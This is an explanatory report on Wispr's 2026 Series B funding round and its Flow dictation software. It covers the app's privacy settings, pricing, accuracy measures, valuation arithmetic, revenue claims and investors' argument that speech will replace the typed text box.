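# Wispr's $2 billion Series B and the claim that speech will replace the text box

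## Wispr, its dictation software and the August 2026 funding round

Wispr is a San Francisco company that makes Wispr Flow, a dictation app that turns speech into text wherever the user's cursor is, such as in an email, a document or the prompt field of an AI chatbot. On 17 August 2026, Wispr announced that investors were buying $280 million of newly issued shares at a price that valued the whole company at $2 billion. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that already held a stake in Wispr, led the deal, which was a Series B, the round that follows a start-up's seed and Series A rounds. Menlo argues that AI models are now good enough but the way people instruct them is not, and that speech will replace the typed text box.

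Tanay Kothari, Wispr's co-founder and chief executive, gave the round's terms in *Our Series B, and what it means for you*. Notable Capital, NEA, Neo Ventures and 8VC invested again. Acrew, Forerunner, Goodwater, Peak XV and PLUS Capital invested for the first time, along with a dozen athletes, including the quarterback Joe Burrow and the basketball player Klay Thompson. *Wispr raises $280M to power up natural speech-to-text using AI* (Dotson, 2026) also lists MVP Ventures and Together Fund, and the business news site Verdict adds Activate. The round brought Wispr's total funding to $361 million.

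### From silent speech to Flow

Kothari and his co-founder Sahaj Garg met in a Stanford dormitory on their first day as students and started Wispr in 2021. *Wispr talks its way to a $2 billion valuation* (Garfinkle, 2026) traces the idea to *Iron Man*, a film Kothari saw at age ten, in which the hero talks to his computer, JARVIS. Before dictation, the founders worked on wearable devices and "silent speech", a way to control a computer without making an audible sound.

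Wispr's old news page has headlines from that period about a $4.6 million seed round, $10 million for "thought-controlled computing", and a wearable that would pick up neural signals. The American Bazaar, a news site, describes the planned product as a device for typing by mouthing words, and Flow as the software interface Wispr had designed for it. The hardware never caught on, but the software turned out to be useful with an ordinary microphone.

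A data policy that Wispr published in May 2024 already describes Flow running in the background and pasting text into the active text box. Wispr launched Flow publicly on 30 September 2024, for the Mac only, and announced a $12 million investment the same day. This brought its total funding to $26 million, so it had raised about $14 million during its hardware years. It later released versions for Windows, iPhone and Android.

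### One sentence through the software

Suppose a user dictates a message to a colleague, saying, "Um, let's meet Bryan on Tuesday, no, Wednesday at three." Of the ten words, one is a filler, one is a mistake the speaker corrects at once, and one is a name with two common spellings.

According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, the user holds down a shortcut key (Fn on a Mac, Ctrl+Win+Alt on Windows), speaks, and lets go. Flow works at the level of the operating system, so the same shortcut works in a mail program, a code editor or a browser. Mehta (2025) reports in *As its voice dictation app takes off, Wispr secures $25M* that before Wispr redesigned its introduction for new users, many less technical users tried dictation inside Flow's own window, never learned that it worked elsewhere, and stopped using it.

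While the key is down, Flow records the audio and streams it in encrypted form to Wispr's servers, along with some context. Flow always uses the name of the app and the text around the cursor, and if a setting named Context Awareness is on, it may also send relevant text from the rest of the active window. Wispr's *Enterprise privacy & security overview* explains why with the example of a support agent answering a customer's ticket. Flow spells the name "Bryan" with a "y" because it appears that way in the ticket. The audio alone couldn't settle the spelling, since "Bryan" and "Brian" sound the same.

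A speech recognition model on the servers converts the sound into a transcript. It uses the user's personal dictionary, a list of names and technical terms that grows with use. If the user changes "Brian" to "Bryan" after a dictation, Flow can detect the edit in the text box and add the new spelling to the dictionary.

At this point the transcript still contains everything the speaker said, including "um" and "Tuesday". A language model then removes the filler, treats "no, Wednesday" as a correction of "Tuesday", adds punctuation and adjusts the format to the app, making it more formal in an email than in a chat. The result is "Let's meet Bryan on Wednesday at 3." Flow inserts it at the cursor and saves a copy on the device. *Investing in Wispr*, by Forerunner, one of the new investors, reports a harder case. The writer dictated a text message about a dinner reservation, changed the time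 halfway through and listed alternatives, and got back a message that was clear and correct.

Cleanup distinguishes Flow from older dictation software, but it can introduce errors that are harder to notice. A cleanup error can leave a fluent sentence with the wrong day in it, whereas a recognition error often leaves a word that looks out of place.

Wispr runs most of this processing on infrastructure it manages but forwards some requests to outside AI providers. At the time of the round, it was only starting to replace technology bought from other companies with its own. It previewed Canto, its first proprietary speech model, on the day of the announcement and introduced it on 17 September 2026.

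### What leaves the device

Wispr's *Data Controls* states that transcription always takes place in the cloud, so every dictation leaves the device. The settings control only what happens to the recording afterwards.

Wispr's *Manage data sharing, cloud storage and local history* explains the two settings that matter most. "Improve the model for everyone" lets Wispr use a person's audio, transcripts and edits to evaluate and train its models. "Dictation cloud storage" keeps transcripts, audio and history on Wispr's servers so the user can access them from other devices. Both are on unless the user or an organisation turns them off, and turning one off does not affect the other. Signing out turns cloud storage back on.

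With the first switch off, Wispr no longer gets the content of dictations for model improvement, but Flow still uploads details about each one: its length in words and seconds, the app, the web address, the time, the microphone, the detected language and statistics on edits. If the user reports a dictation as faulty, however, Wispr keeps it and can train on it.

Much of what people have written about Flow refers to "Privacy Mode", a name whose meaning has changed. In March 2026, Wispr's *Privacy Mode & Data Retention* described it as a single setting under which the servers processed the audio, returned the text and immediately discarded both. Wispr has since replaced it with the training switch and made storage a separate setting. People who had Privacy Mode on remain excluded from model training, but anyone who now wants the full earlier protection has to turn off both switches.

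Context Awareness is a third control and the most intrusive, because it concerns text that the user may never have dictated. Wispr's *Privacy Policy* calls it optional, but it is on by default on desktop computers, according to Wispr's *Security Overview*. On Mac and Windows, Flow does not read the contents of password fields. Wispr's contracts forbid outside AI providers from training on any customer's data and from retaining dictation data.

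These defaults also matter commercially. Pulse 2.0's *Wispr Raises $280 Million At $2 Billion Valuation* reports that Wispr trained Canto on real-world usage data, while competing systems rely more on clean recordings. That data probably comes from ordinary users who leave sharing on. Wispr locks sharing off for every organisation on its Enterprise plan, so these large customers supply none.

Organisations also tend to ask for an outside audit before they buy. Wispr now lists a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor gives an opinion on how a company's security controls worked over several months, and a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Both came from the audit firm A-LIGN and replace an earlier set. According to Wispr's *Compliance Certifications & Standards*, the previous SOC 2 report came from ACCORP Partners and covered February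 to May 2025. Wispr had worked towards compliance with Delve, a start-up that advertised having made Wispr compliant in two weeks. In March 2026, Wispr announced a completely new audit in its *Timeline for New SOC 2 Audit*, citing the seriousness of allegations about Delve. It also moved its compliance monitoring to a different supplier, Drata. The SOC 2 audit covers the dictation app. For medical users, Wispr offers terms under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, on its two most expensive plans.

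### What Flow costs

Flow is free up to a weekly limit. Wispr's *Flow plans and what's included* lists an allowance for each platform, after which the app slows down, and a maximum, after which it stops taking dictation until the weekly reset. The allowance is 2,000 words and the maximum 5,000 on Mac and Windows, 2,500 and 3,000 on Android, and 550 and 750 on the iPhone. A person who dictates 100 words a day on an iPhone therefore passes the allowance on the sixth day. The paid plans remove the limits. American list prices in late 2026 were as follows:

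| Plan | Per user, billed monthly | Per user per month, billed yearly | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 | Dictation up to the weekly limits |
| Pro | $15 | $12 | Unlimited dictation, team billing |
| Growth | $23 | $18 | Single sign-on, organisation-wide privacy controls |
| Growth with Notetaker | $33 | $26 | Transcripts and summaries of meetings |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | Negotiated | Managed deployment, custom contracts, dedicated support |

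Students pay half price for Pro. Wispr's documents disagree about training on members' data under Growth, which might matter to a business buyer. The plan guide says this training is always off, while Wispr's *Pricing* says a Growth administrator controls it and that it is "locked off" only under Enterprise.

### Two ways to count mistakes

Kothari writes that Wispr will spend the first and largest part of the new money on accuracy. Whether that spending achieves anything depends on how one defines accuracy, and Wispr uses two measures on which the same text can score very differently.

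Word error rate, or WER, is the standard measure for speech recognition. It compares the software's transcript with a correct one and counts the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words that the software substituted, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If the software turns the ten words from before, "um let's meet Bryan on Tuesday no Wednesday at three", into "um let's all meet Brian on Tuesday no Wednesday three", it has inserted "all", substituted "Brian" for "Bryan" and left out "at". With one error of each type, the WER is 3/10, or 30%. Because insertions count, the rate can rise above 100%. Every error counts equally, whether or not it changes the meaning of a message.

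Now suppose that the software hears all ten words correctly and writes them down. The WER is zero. The user still cannot send the message, and has to delete "um", "Tuesday" and "no" first. Flow's cleaned version, which the user could send as it stands, leaves out exactly those three words. Scored against the literal transcript, it has three omissions and a WER of 30%, the same as the garbled version. (This assumes that the scorer treats "three" and "3" as equal, as is usual.)

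Using a different reference transcript solves this problem. If the reference is the seven-word message that the speaker meant, "let's meet Bryan on Wednesday at three", the cleaned text has a WER of zero and the literal transcript has a WER of 3/7, or 43%. Both calculations are legitimate, so a WER figure for a product like Flow means little unless one knows whether the testers scored the raw transcript or the finished text, and which reference they used.

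Wispr's internal measure avoids this difficulty by measuring the result. The zero edit rate is the share of what a user says that comes back needing no change. Kothari calls it a deliberately unforgiving way to keep score. It is certainly closer to what a customer wants, but its first problem is the unit, because a share of words can differ widely from a share of whole dictations. If a system gets each word right 95% of the time, and the errors fall independently, the probability that a 20-word message needs no edits is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. For 90% of such messages to need no edits, the system could get only about one word in 190 wrong.

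In a November 2025 press release, Wispr (2025) said that 90% of what users dictate with Flow needs no edits, compared with about 10% for tools such as Apple's Siri. The release does not specify whether it counted words or dictations. The August 2026 announcement defines the zero edit rate and sets it as the company's target for the coming years, but does not give the current rate.

If Wispr uses the edit statistics that Flow uploads to calculate how often a text needed no change, it will count as successes texts with mistakes that the user overlooked or, in a casual message, didn't bother to fix.

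### How the money came in

Wispr has announced four investments since it launched Flow.

| Announced | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Total raised by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Investment at Flow's launch | $12 million | Matt Kraning | $26 million |
| June 2025 | Series A | $30 million | Menlo Ventures | $56 million |
| 20 November 2025 | Series A extension | $25 million | Notable Capital | $81 million |
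| 17 August 2026 | Series B | $280 million | Menlo Ventures | $361 million |

Matt Kraning is connected to three of the four. He co-founded Expanse, a security company that Palo Alto Networks bought for $1.25 billion, and was still an executive at Palo Alto Networks when he led the 2024 investment as a private backer. By the time Wispr (2025) announced the Series A, he was a partner at Menlo. He led that round for the firm and took a seat on Wispr's board.

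Menlo's earlier investment affects how much one can infer from the price. Kraning has seen Wispr's accounts, which an outside bidder would not have, and he chose to invest far more money. But Menlo also gains on paper when the shares it already owns rise in value, so a price from an existing owner is weaker evidence than a price from a new investor. First-time investors joined the same round, which partly offsets this weakness. Forerunner writes that it pursued the founders before they were raising money.

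The November 2025 extension likewise began with the investors. Kothari told Mehta that Wispr had plenty of cash and that he had not planned to raise more until Notable's Hans Tung and the podcaster Steven Bartlett, whose Flight Fund took part, approached him. That round valued the company at $700 million. On 12 May 2026, Briefs' *Wispr Is In Talks To Raise At A $2 Billion Price Tag* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of negotiations at a $2 billion valuation. The price was therefore under discussion three months before the completed deal became public, and it reflects what investors knew in the spring.

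Accounts of this sequence conflict in two places. Garfinkle writes in August that Wispr had raised capital "just six months ago", which suggests a round in February 2026. The Next Web's *Wispr raised $280mn at $2bn to argue the text box is finished* reports that Menlo also led the previous round.

Wispr's funding totals rule out a February round that raised new money. The company had raised $81 million by November 2025, and adding the $280 million Series B gives $361 million, the total in the August announcement. A sale of existing shares between investors would not appear in that total. The six-month figure probably comes from the company, since Pulse 2.0, which follows Wispr's press material closely, dates the Series B to six months after an "oversubscribed Series A2". That label fits the November extension. The two announcements were nine months apart, but the talks in May came six months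 after November, so Wispr may have counted to the agreement rather than the announcement.

The evidence that Notable Capital led the Series A extension is solid. Wispr's release and Mehta's report both name it as the lead investor, as does *SLS Client Wispr Raises $25MM Series A Extension from Notable Capital*, published by Silicon Legal, the law firm that handled the deal for Wispr. Menlo led the Series A five months earlier, and The Next Web seems to have treated the extension as part of that round.

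### What the $2 billion refers to

In its announcement, Wispr gave a valuation of $2 billion without specifying whether it was pre-money or post-money. A pre-money valuation is the value of the existing shares at the price set in the round. A post-money valuation adds the cash raised in the round.

If the $2 billion valuation is post-money, the Series B investors hold 14% of Wispr ($280 million of $2 billion). If it is pre-money, the company was worth $2.28 billion after the round, and they hold 12.3%.

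The distinction also affects estimates of how fast Wispr's value has grown. Reports such as Outlook Business' *Wispr Flow raised $280 million in a Series B round*, which cites Reuters, describe a near-tripling in nine months, from $700 million to $2 billion. Sacra gives the $700 million as a post-money figure. Existing shareholders' gain is the change from that figure to the pre-money value of the Series B, which excludes the new cash. If $2 billion is post-money, the pre-money value was $1.72 billion and each share rose by a factor of about 2.5. If $2 billion is pre-money, the factor is about 2.9. Any shares Wispr issued to employees between the rounds would lower both factors slightly.

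Several other terms are not public, including whether the Series B investors get their money back first if Wispr is sold. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which typically carry this right, while founders' and employees' shares do not. If the Series B investors have it and Wispr later sells for $500 million, they would take back their $280 million and leave $220 million for everyone else. Without it, their 14% stake would bring them $70 million. Investors with this protection can agree to a high price more easily, because they lose nothing unless the company sells for less than the amount they can claim first. A valuation such as Wispr's $2 billion, which multiplies their share price by all the shares in the company, would then overstate what the ordinary shares are worth.

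Wispr has not disclosed whether the whole $280 million went into the company. Start-ups of this size sometimes let founders and early employees sell some of their shares in the same transaction, and that money goes to the sellers. Kothari's total of $361 million counts the full amount as capital raised, which suggests but does not confirm that all the shares were new. Menlo's share of the round is also unknown, though Kraning describes the deal as one of the largest AI investments in the firm's history.

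### Where the money is to go

The $280 million is about three and a half times what Wispr had raised before in total. Kothari says most of it will go to research on speech models to raise the zero edit rate, and to bringing the results to every place where people already talk and type. He gives no dollar breakdown. Pulse 2.0 also lists recruitment and new products as uses of the money, and Verdict mentions the company's move into meeting transcription, where it had launched a notetaker the week before.

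Much of the research will take place in the Wispr Advanced Interfaces Lab, which opened in July 2026 under Ariya Rastrow, a founding member of the team behind Amazon's Alexa. The lab's remit extends beyond dictation to software that carries out spoken requests instead of returning text, and to wearable devices, which Wispr's founders never quite gave up on. In *Wispr Raises new funding, to Build the Voice OS*, Kothari (2025) listed "sub-audible speech" among the problems he was hiring for.

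## The investors' argument that speech will replace the text box

Menlo published its case for Wispr on the day of the funding announcement. Its author is Matt Kraning, the Menlo partner on Wispr's board, who gave shorter versions in Wispr's press material and in an email to Garfinkle. In the post, which The Next Web quotes, he writes that the leading AI companies have built "superhuman AI intelligences" but not "delightful and effective human interfaces". Put together, his statements form an argument with five premises:

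1. AI models can now understand and reason. Kraning told Garfinkle that the labs have "mostly solved intelligence".
2. Ordinary people still struggle to convey to a model what they want.
3. Typing is the constraint. In a statement carried by Pulse 2.0, Kraning calls typing into a text box "a tax on thought".
4. Dictation is the way into a larger market. In Kraning's view, customers pay to be spared the keyboard, so Wispr will come to compete with software for managing work and meetings, and in the end with the box into which people type their prompts to AI.
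5. A specialist company will serve that market better than a built-in feature. Kraning argues that free dictation has existed for a decade and almost nobody uses it, because a feature can transcribe but acting on what the speaker intends takes a company.

The claim that the text box is "finished" comes from The Next Web's headline. Kraning says only that Wispr is building "what comes after the text box", which leaves open whether people will still use the text box too.

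In 2025, when Menlo led Wispr's Series A, Kraning argued that speech would replace the keyboard, not the text box. In Menlo Ventures' *Why We’re Betting Wispr Will Kill the Keyboard* (2025), he described the keyboard as a tool from the mechanical era and wrote that smartphones had made average typing speeds worse. But people can give up the keyboard and still use text boxes all day, as Flow's users do. Kraning has since extended his argument to the text box, while the main product still does the same job.

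### Three claims about the text box

The prediction that speech will replace the text box can mean three things:

1. **Speech replaces typing, while text fields remain.** People dictate their emails and documents, and the words land in the same boxes as before.
2. **Speech replaces the typed prompt to AI.** People tell a chatbot or an agent (software that carries out a task of several steps) what they want instead of writing it out.
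3. **Software acts on spoken intent and returns no text.** A user asks for a meeting with Bryan on Wednesday, and the meeting appears in both calendars. Menlo calls this "voice-to-outcome".

Flow inserts text into text boxes, so its success is direct evidence only that speech can replace typing. Its users could double the number of words they dictate by dictating more emails, without speaking any prompts to an AI model. A dictated prompt also goes into a text box, where the user can read and edit it before sending it. People who like dictating messages may still want to see the text of a spoken request before software acts on it.

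Kraning says that Wispr "isn't a dictation market", so by his own account the investment depends on the two claims for which Flow provides the least evidence.

### The planned route to voice-to-outcome

Wispr's founders want to replace the text box by making speech a habit. Garg (2025), in *From Voice Dictation to Voice Interface*, starts with typing, the one thing people do a hundred times a day on a computer. Wispr would then add ten things they do ten times a day, and later an extension store for the hundred things they might do once a week.

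Garg's examples for the middle stage include sending a message without opening the messaging app, polishing text in place instead of copying it into ChatGPT, and asking about something on the screen. He leaves out booking a flight or a taxi, the usual demonstration of a voice assistant. Wispr had already built that, and Garg calls it basically "useless" because people seldom book flights and speech hardly speeds up booking.

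Sacra's *Wispr Moves From Dictation To Automation* reports that in December 2025 Wispr called Wispr Actions a major focus. The product would draft replies, among other things. Kothari calls this stage "voice-to-action" in The Deep View's *Wispr Flow preps voice AI’s next breakthrough*, an interview in a newsletter edition that Wispr sponsored. He says that a developer ecosystem and wearable hardware would follow, that each phase "has to earn the next", and that Wispr is concentrating on voice input for now.

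The Wispr Advanced Interfaces Lab does the company's longer-term research. Its head, Ariya Rastrow, joined Amazon in 2012 and helped build and lead a team of about 400 people working on Alexa. In his post introducing the lab on Wispr's website, he recalls watching customers speak to an Echo device from 20 or 30 feet away in 2014 and get an instant response. A decade later, people still used voice assistants mainly for weather, music, timers, reminders and news. Rastrow thinks this was because the assistants recognized speech well enough but could interpret only what people literally said, not what they wanted.

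If Rastrow is right, better models will supply what was missing. Wispr's investors instead attribute the same history to recognition errors. Forerunner's writer describes a six-year-old shouting the name of the cartoon *Bluey* at a television remote that keeps getting it wrong, and Kraning, in a 2025 post, blames high error rates and constant corrections. A less hopeful explanation is that people limited themselves to requests like timers and songs because speech suits those best. People can make them with their hands full, they need no screen, and they do no harm when they go wrong. If this explanation is right, smarter models will add fewer kinds of request than Rastrow expects.

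In most current voice systems, one model converts speech into text, another generates a response, and a third reads the response aloud. Rastrow considers this the wrong design for the next decade. He argues that much of what a speaker means comes from outside the recording, such as the open document, the people involved and earlier conversations. He also argues that the best response is often to do something or show something on a screen, rather than to speak.

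Neither reason strictly requires removing the transcript. A system can give a model both the transcript and the open document, and Flow already does something similar when it uses the text around the cursor to spell a name. The stronger reason to give a model the audio itself is that a transcript loses the tone of voice. Pike (2026), in *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out*, gives the example of "okay", which can express agreement, doubt or an order to leave the room, depending on how a person says it.

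The lab's page on Wispr's site sums up the replacement as "voice in, UI [user interface] out". In Rastrow's example, an engineer asks aloud what changed in the last 24 hours that could explain a slowdown. The software gathers measurements, code changes and alerts, then builds a screen specifically for that problem, with a timeline and a ranking of suspected causes. Voice-to-outcome spares the engineer from typing the request, but there is still plenty of text to read while clicking through the evidence.

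Other companies want the software to reply in speech. Alex Smola, a former Amazon scientist, told Fortune (2026) that voice models were good enough for the next leap in how people and machines interact. His company, Boson AI, was about to release a model that takes in speech and returns speech. Rastrow thinks such products make compelling demonstrations but have limited practical use.

Pike's figures support Rastrow on this point. People read faster than they listen. They also tolerate a delay of about a second before something appears on a screen, but only about a fifth of a second in a fluid spoken conversation. Pike also reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy favours the same combination of spoken input and visual output.

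The lab has not yet replaced the chain that Rastrow wants to abandon. Its first model, Canto, performs the first step of that chain, turning speech into text.

### How other investors make the case

Acrew's partners say the problem with dictation is the editing it requires. In *Why We Backed Wispr*, Rosenthal, Kolodny and colleagues argue that the speech industry spent a decade improving word accuracy, although people who dictate a message only want to know whether they can send it without editing. Kraning made the same point in 2025, calculating that even at 98% word accuracy, about four in five 80-word messages would need a correction.

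Rosenthal and colleagues argue that these corrections are also Wispr's main advantage over competitors. When a user fixes a dictation, Wispr can learn what the person meant, which app they were using, and where the model went wrong. A rival can buy clean recordings but not this combination of speech, context and correction. The investors describe the data as coming from "opted-in" dictations, though the setting that lets Wispr train on dictations is on by default for ordinary users.

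The advantage is plausible for dictation but may not carry over to voice-to-outcome, where there is no text for the user to correct. Wispr would have to learn from other signs of failure, such as a user cancelling a meeting the software had just arranged. Its store of edited sentences could help with names and vocabulary but contains few examples of people approving or reversing an action.

Forerunner calls Flow a potential "definitive input layer" between people and technology. It argues that people reorganise their work around a tool once they can rely on it, so it expects trust to matter more than having the newest model. This fits Garg's plan to start with a frequent habit. But that habit is dictating into text boxes, and Forerunner offers no evidence that users extend the same trust to software that sends messages or changes documents for them.

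Writing for Betaworks, an investment firm that is not among Wispr's announced backers, Crook (2026) argues in *Voice is the Gateway Drug to Next-Gen AI* that the main change is that models can now use untidy speech, since computers could always hear people. Someone typing an instruction tends to write only the conclusion, while someone speaking often includes the question that started the thought, a first guess and the evidence that changed it, all of which can help a model understand the conclusion.

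This is a good argument for spoken prompts, but it fits Wispr's product poorly because Flow's cleanup step removes fillers and abandoned statements, which are part of the untidiness that Crook values. If a model can interpret "Tuesday, no, Wednesday" as Wednesday, it doesn't need Flow to tidy the sentence first, so cleanup is more useful when the reader is a colleague.

### The forecast that the input box would disappear

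Crook's essay opens with a forecast by Marc Andrusko, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In December 2025 he said that the input box would disappear as the main interface for AI applications by 2026. *Big Ideas 2026* (Zhang, Wang and Andrusko, 2025) describes a move from prompting to execution. In a transcript on the investment platform Longport, Andrusko explains that the next applications will observe what the user is doing and require far fewer prompts. He was not talking about speech, although the forecast looks like a prediction about speech at the top of an essay about voice.

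The forecast was wrong about 2026. Crook concedes that the input box "is not gone", but says developers no longer design their products around it. Even that claim is doubtful. Haldar observes in *Human-Agent Interaction Is Becoming the Bottleneck* that the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code, and business software such as Linear and Attio, have converged on similar layouts with a chat at the centre. In May 2026, Pike said most people still used language models by typing text and getting formatted text back.

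Andrusko may have been right about the direction but too early on the date. That would not help the case for speech, because an agent that notices an unanswered email and drafts a reply saves its user from dictating as well as typing. Wispr seems to have allowed for this, since one of the lab's four stated aims is to build interfaces that help people proactively.

### How well the premises hold up

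Few people in this debate dispute that models can reason, but the most capable ones can be too slow for live speech. Pike wrote in May 2026 that ChatGPT's voice mode was far less capable than the best text models, because developers generally use small models for voice to keep responses fast enough. Wispr's *Canto* (2026) reports a similar problem in dictation. A much larger Google model did better on the most difficult recordings, but Wispr considers it unsuitable for real-time use. Faster hardware and better small models could remove this limit.

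A voice tool that reasons well can also still be unreliable. Garg writes that he would stop using one that messaged the wrong Matt even 20% of the time. At that rate, someone who sends ten messages a day would send two to the wrong person. With dictation, the user can see an error before pressing "send", but software that acts immediately must either make far fewer errors or ask for confirmation, which reduces the time saved.

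Kraning's second premise, that people struggle to convey what they want, is convincing, but it does not by itself show that speech is the answer. The Next Web points to Amber, a start-up in Aachen that raised €7 million in the same week. Amber also argues that the competition between models is more or less over, but concludes that the context people give them is what matters now. Wispr's *Advancing HCI* lists frustrations that entering words faster would not fix: before expressing a thought, people have to decide whether it is a text, an email or a reminder, find the right app and tab, and perhaps annotate a screenshot or search for an old link.

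AI Engineer reports that Ted Johnson, co-founder of JoinIn AI, separates the channel that carries a person's intent, the range of meaning an interface allows, and the rules of the exchange. Speech changes the channel. It can also widen the range of meaning if the software uses tone, but a person who has to make a request, wait, and then rephrase it is following the same rules as before. Haldar agrees that interaction has become the bottleneck, and blames the chat interface. Speech also adds ambiguities that typed text does not have, which Garg discusses in SE Radio's *Sahaj Garg on Designing for Ambiguity in Human Input*.

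The premise that typing is the constraint depends on how much of a task is typing. In LinearB's *Breaking the keyboard bottleneck*, Garg calls the keyboard the ultimate bottleneck for programmers who instruct AI to write code. Suppose such a programmer types an instruction in one minute and spends four minutes checking the result. If speech is four times as fast as typing, the lower end of Rastrow's estimate, the instruction takes 15 seconds and the task falls from 300 seconds to 255, a saving of 15%. For someone who spends four minutes typing an email and one minute rereading it, speech cuts the task from 300 seconds to 120, a saving of 60%. On these assumptions, the premise is much stronger for ordinary dictation than for short prompts to AI.

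Text has other advantages that a comparison of speeds leaves out. A writer can silently skim it, move a sentence or change a single word. Pike expects that voice will never be the only way to control a computer, because people often can't speak aloud for social or confidentiality reasons and some tasks need the precision of a mouse. Acrew's partners say they whisper into their devices at the office, which they admit looks "a little ridiculous". Crook adds that a screen provides a record of what was said, which matters when a model makes something up, and recommends starting with text when setting up agents that have to be reliable. Flow keeps most of these advantages because its output is text. A system that went straight from speech to action would lose them unless it also displayed its interpretation of the speech.

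Wispr's notetaker is a first step from dictation into a larger market. *Wispr Raises $280M to Expand Voice AI Beyond Dictation* (Carey, 2026) describes the company's expansion into meetings and business workflows. But a larger market also has more competitors. The notetaker alone competes with Granola, Fireflies and Read AI, and a user who likes Flow for emails has no particular reason to choose Wispr for meetings unless the two products work better together.

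The last premise, that a specialist will beat a built-in feature, seems the weakest. Sacra's *OS Dictation Threat to Wispr* points out that Apple, Microsoft and Google can improve the voice input in their operating systems without having to make money from it, and could restrict the access Flow needs to insert text into other apps. Voice-to-outcome would probably make Wispr more dependent on these companies, since software that acts inside other programs needs more permissions than software that pastes text.

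AI companies also share Kraning's view of typing. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman* that Brockman calls clicking and typing a "phase". If he means it, OpenAI has a strong reason to build the replacement itself, which could erode Wispr's lead. Better models may also erode it, because a model that can understand rough transcripts makes free transcription good enough for prompts.

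Wispr's best answer is its neutrality. Rastrow wants the software to send each request to the model or tool that suits it best on quality, speed and cost. OpenAI or Google would have little incentive to send their users to a competitor. This gives an independent company an opening if the differences between models remain large enough for users to care.

### What the authors stand to gain

Kraning's commitment to Wispr is much older than the current argument. Papadopoulos, Schoen and Worland (2021), in *Wispr AI*, credit him with introducing the founders to the venture capital firm NEA in September 2021, when they were starting a neurotechnology company. He backed Wispr early with his own money, and wrote in 2025 that he had helped the founders part-time for nearly four years. He therefore knows the company unusually well, but he became involved before Flow existed, so he did not choose Wispr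 by deciding that dictation was the future and then comparing the candidates.

Menlo also has a large stake in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which Garfinkle lists among the companies pursuing dictation or voice. The claim that AI labs have mostly solved intelligence makes Anthropic look good, while the claim that they have not solved the interface does the same for Wispr. If Kraning is wrong about specialists and people end up talking to Claude directly, Menlo would lose on Wispr but could gain on Anthropic. Its investment in Wispr is therefore weaker evidence for his view than the same investment from a firm with no stake in Anthropic.

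Acrew and Forerunner published their arguments to explain why they had just bought Wispr shares. Crook discloses that Betaworks holds a stake in Sandbar, which is making an AI ring that users talk to. Andrusko invests in AI applications for a16z. Pike develops voice agents, so his doubts about voice are more credible because they run against his commercial interest.

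## Revenue, customers and the $2 billion price

An investor who doubts that speech will replace the text box could still accept Wispr's $2 billion price if dictation alone brought in enough money. Wispr has not published its revenue, so outsiders have to judge the price from growth rates and counts of users, customers and words. Nearly all of these figures come from the company or its shareholders.

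Garfinkle reports Wispr's claim that revenue rose by more than 150% in each of the last four quarters, and Rosenthal and colleagues repeat it for Acrew. The Next Web reports that Menlo puts the growth at "over 30 times" in a year. Kothari omits revenue from the announcement and instead reports that people have written more than 60 billion words with Flow. The company and its investors also cite "millions" of users, without specifying whether they mean people who dictated something last month or everyone who ever installed the app.

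The 60 billion figure counts every word dictated since Flow began, including free dictation, so it can only rise. If "millions" means three million people, the average is 20,000 words each. A heavy user can dictate that many in under two weeks. Wu (2026), in *When Product Excellence Meets Monetization Disaster*, describes dictating 70,000 words in 41 days, about 12,000 a week, or six times the free allowance on a computer. Wu calls Flow the best AI product of the year but had paid Wispr nothing, because each referral earned three free months and Wu had made several self-referrals.

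### How fast revenue grew

In its ordinary meaning, growth of 150% a quarter multiplies revenue by 2.5 each time. Over four quarters that gives:

2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 39

People also use such percentages more loosely. If revenue grew *to* 150% of the previous quarter's level, it multiplied by 1.5 each quarter and by only about five over the year. If Wispr compared each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, revenue multiplied by 2.5 over the year.

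Menlo's "over 30 times" is compatible only with the ordinary meaning. But growing 30 times in a year requires only 134% a quarter, and if every quarter exceeded 150%, the total would be more than 39 times. Menlo may have rounded down or started counting from a different month.

An earlier figure also supports this reading. In November 2025, Kothari told Mehta that Flow had grown 40% a month since June, which compounds to 174% a quarter. The later figure of 150% a quarter would fit a company whose growth had slowed a little. But Kothari did not say whether he meant revenue, users or words. He also said that the user base was 100 times as large as a year before, an average growth of 47% a month, so at least one measure was growing faster than the 40% he quoted.

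It is also unclear what Wispr counts as revenue. Fortune (2025) calls annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly rate of current subscription income, "far from trustworthy" because some companies include pilot projects and one-time deals. Wispr and its investors speak of "revenue", which accountants define more strictly, but a private company can use the word as it likes in a press release. If a customer pays $144 in advance for a year of the Pro plan, standard accounting spreads the payment over the year and recognises $36 in the first three months, while a count of cash received includes all $144 at once. A company that persuades many customers to switch from monthly to yearly payment can therefore report a jump in cash that overstates its growth.

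### How many customers Wispr has

The published counts of business customers differ by a factor of more than ten.

| Count | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 125,000 | Pulse 2.0 | Businesses where people use Flow |
| 100,000 | Garfinkle | Businesses that use Flow |
| Tens of thousands | Menlo | Paying businesses |
| More than 10,000 | Wispr, Reuters and Acrew | Enterprises where people use Flow |

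These numbers could all be true. The two largest probably include every employer with at least one user, which Wispr could identify from work email addresses. The gap between them could come from rounding or different dates. Menlo's number would then cover businesses where someone pays, many of them small. "Enterprise" usually means a large organisation, and there are far fewer of those.

Suppose 40 employees of a large insurer use Flow. Five pay for Pro with their own cards, and the insurer has no contract with Wispr. The insurer belongs among the 100,000 businesses, and also among the 10,000 enterprises if "enterprise" refers only to size. Whether it is a "paying business" depends on how Menlo treats personal subscriptions.

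The 10,000 enterprises are unlikely to be 10,000 company contracts. In November 2025, Mehta reported that Wispr had signed 125 companies as enterprise customers. Reaching 10,000 signed contracts nine months later would require 80-fold growth. All Global News' *Wispr Secures $25M Funding for Voice Dictation App* (2025), a rewrite of Mehta's article, instead reports that Wispr was adding 125 enterprise clients *a week*, as does a YesPress profile that names no source. Even at that pace, Wispr would have added only about 4,800 clients by the August announcement.

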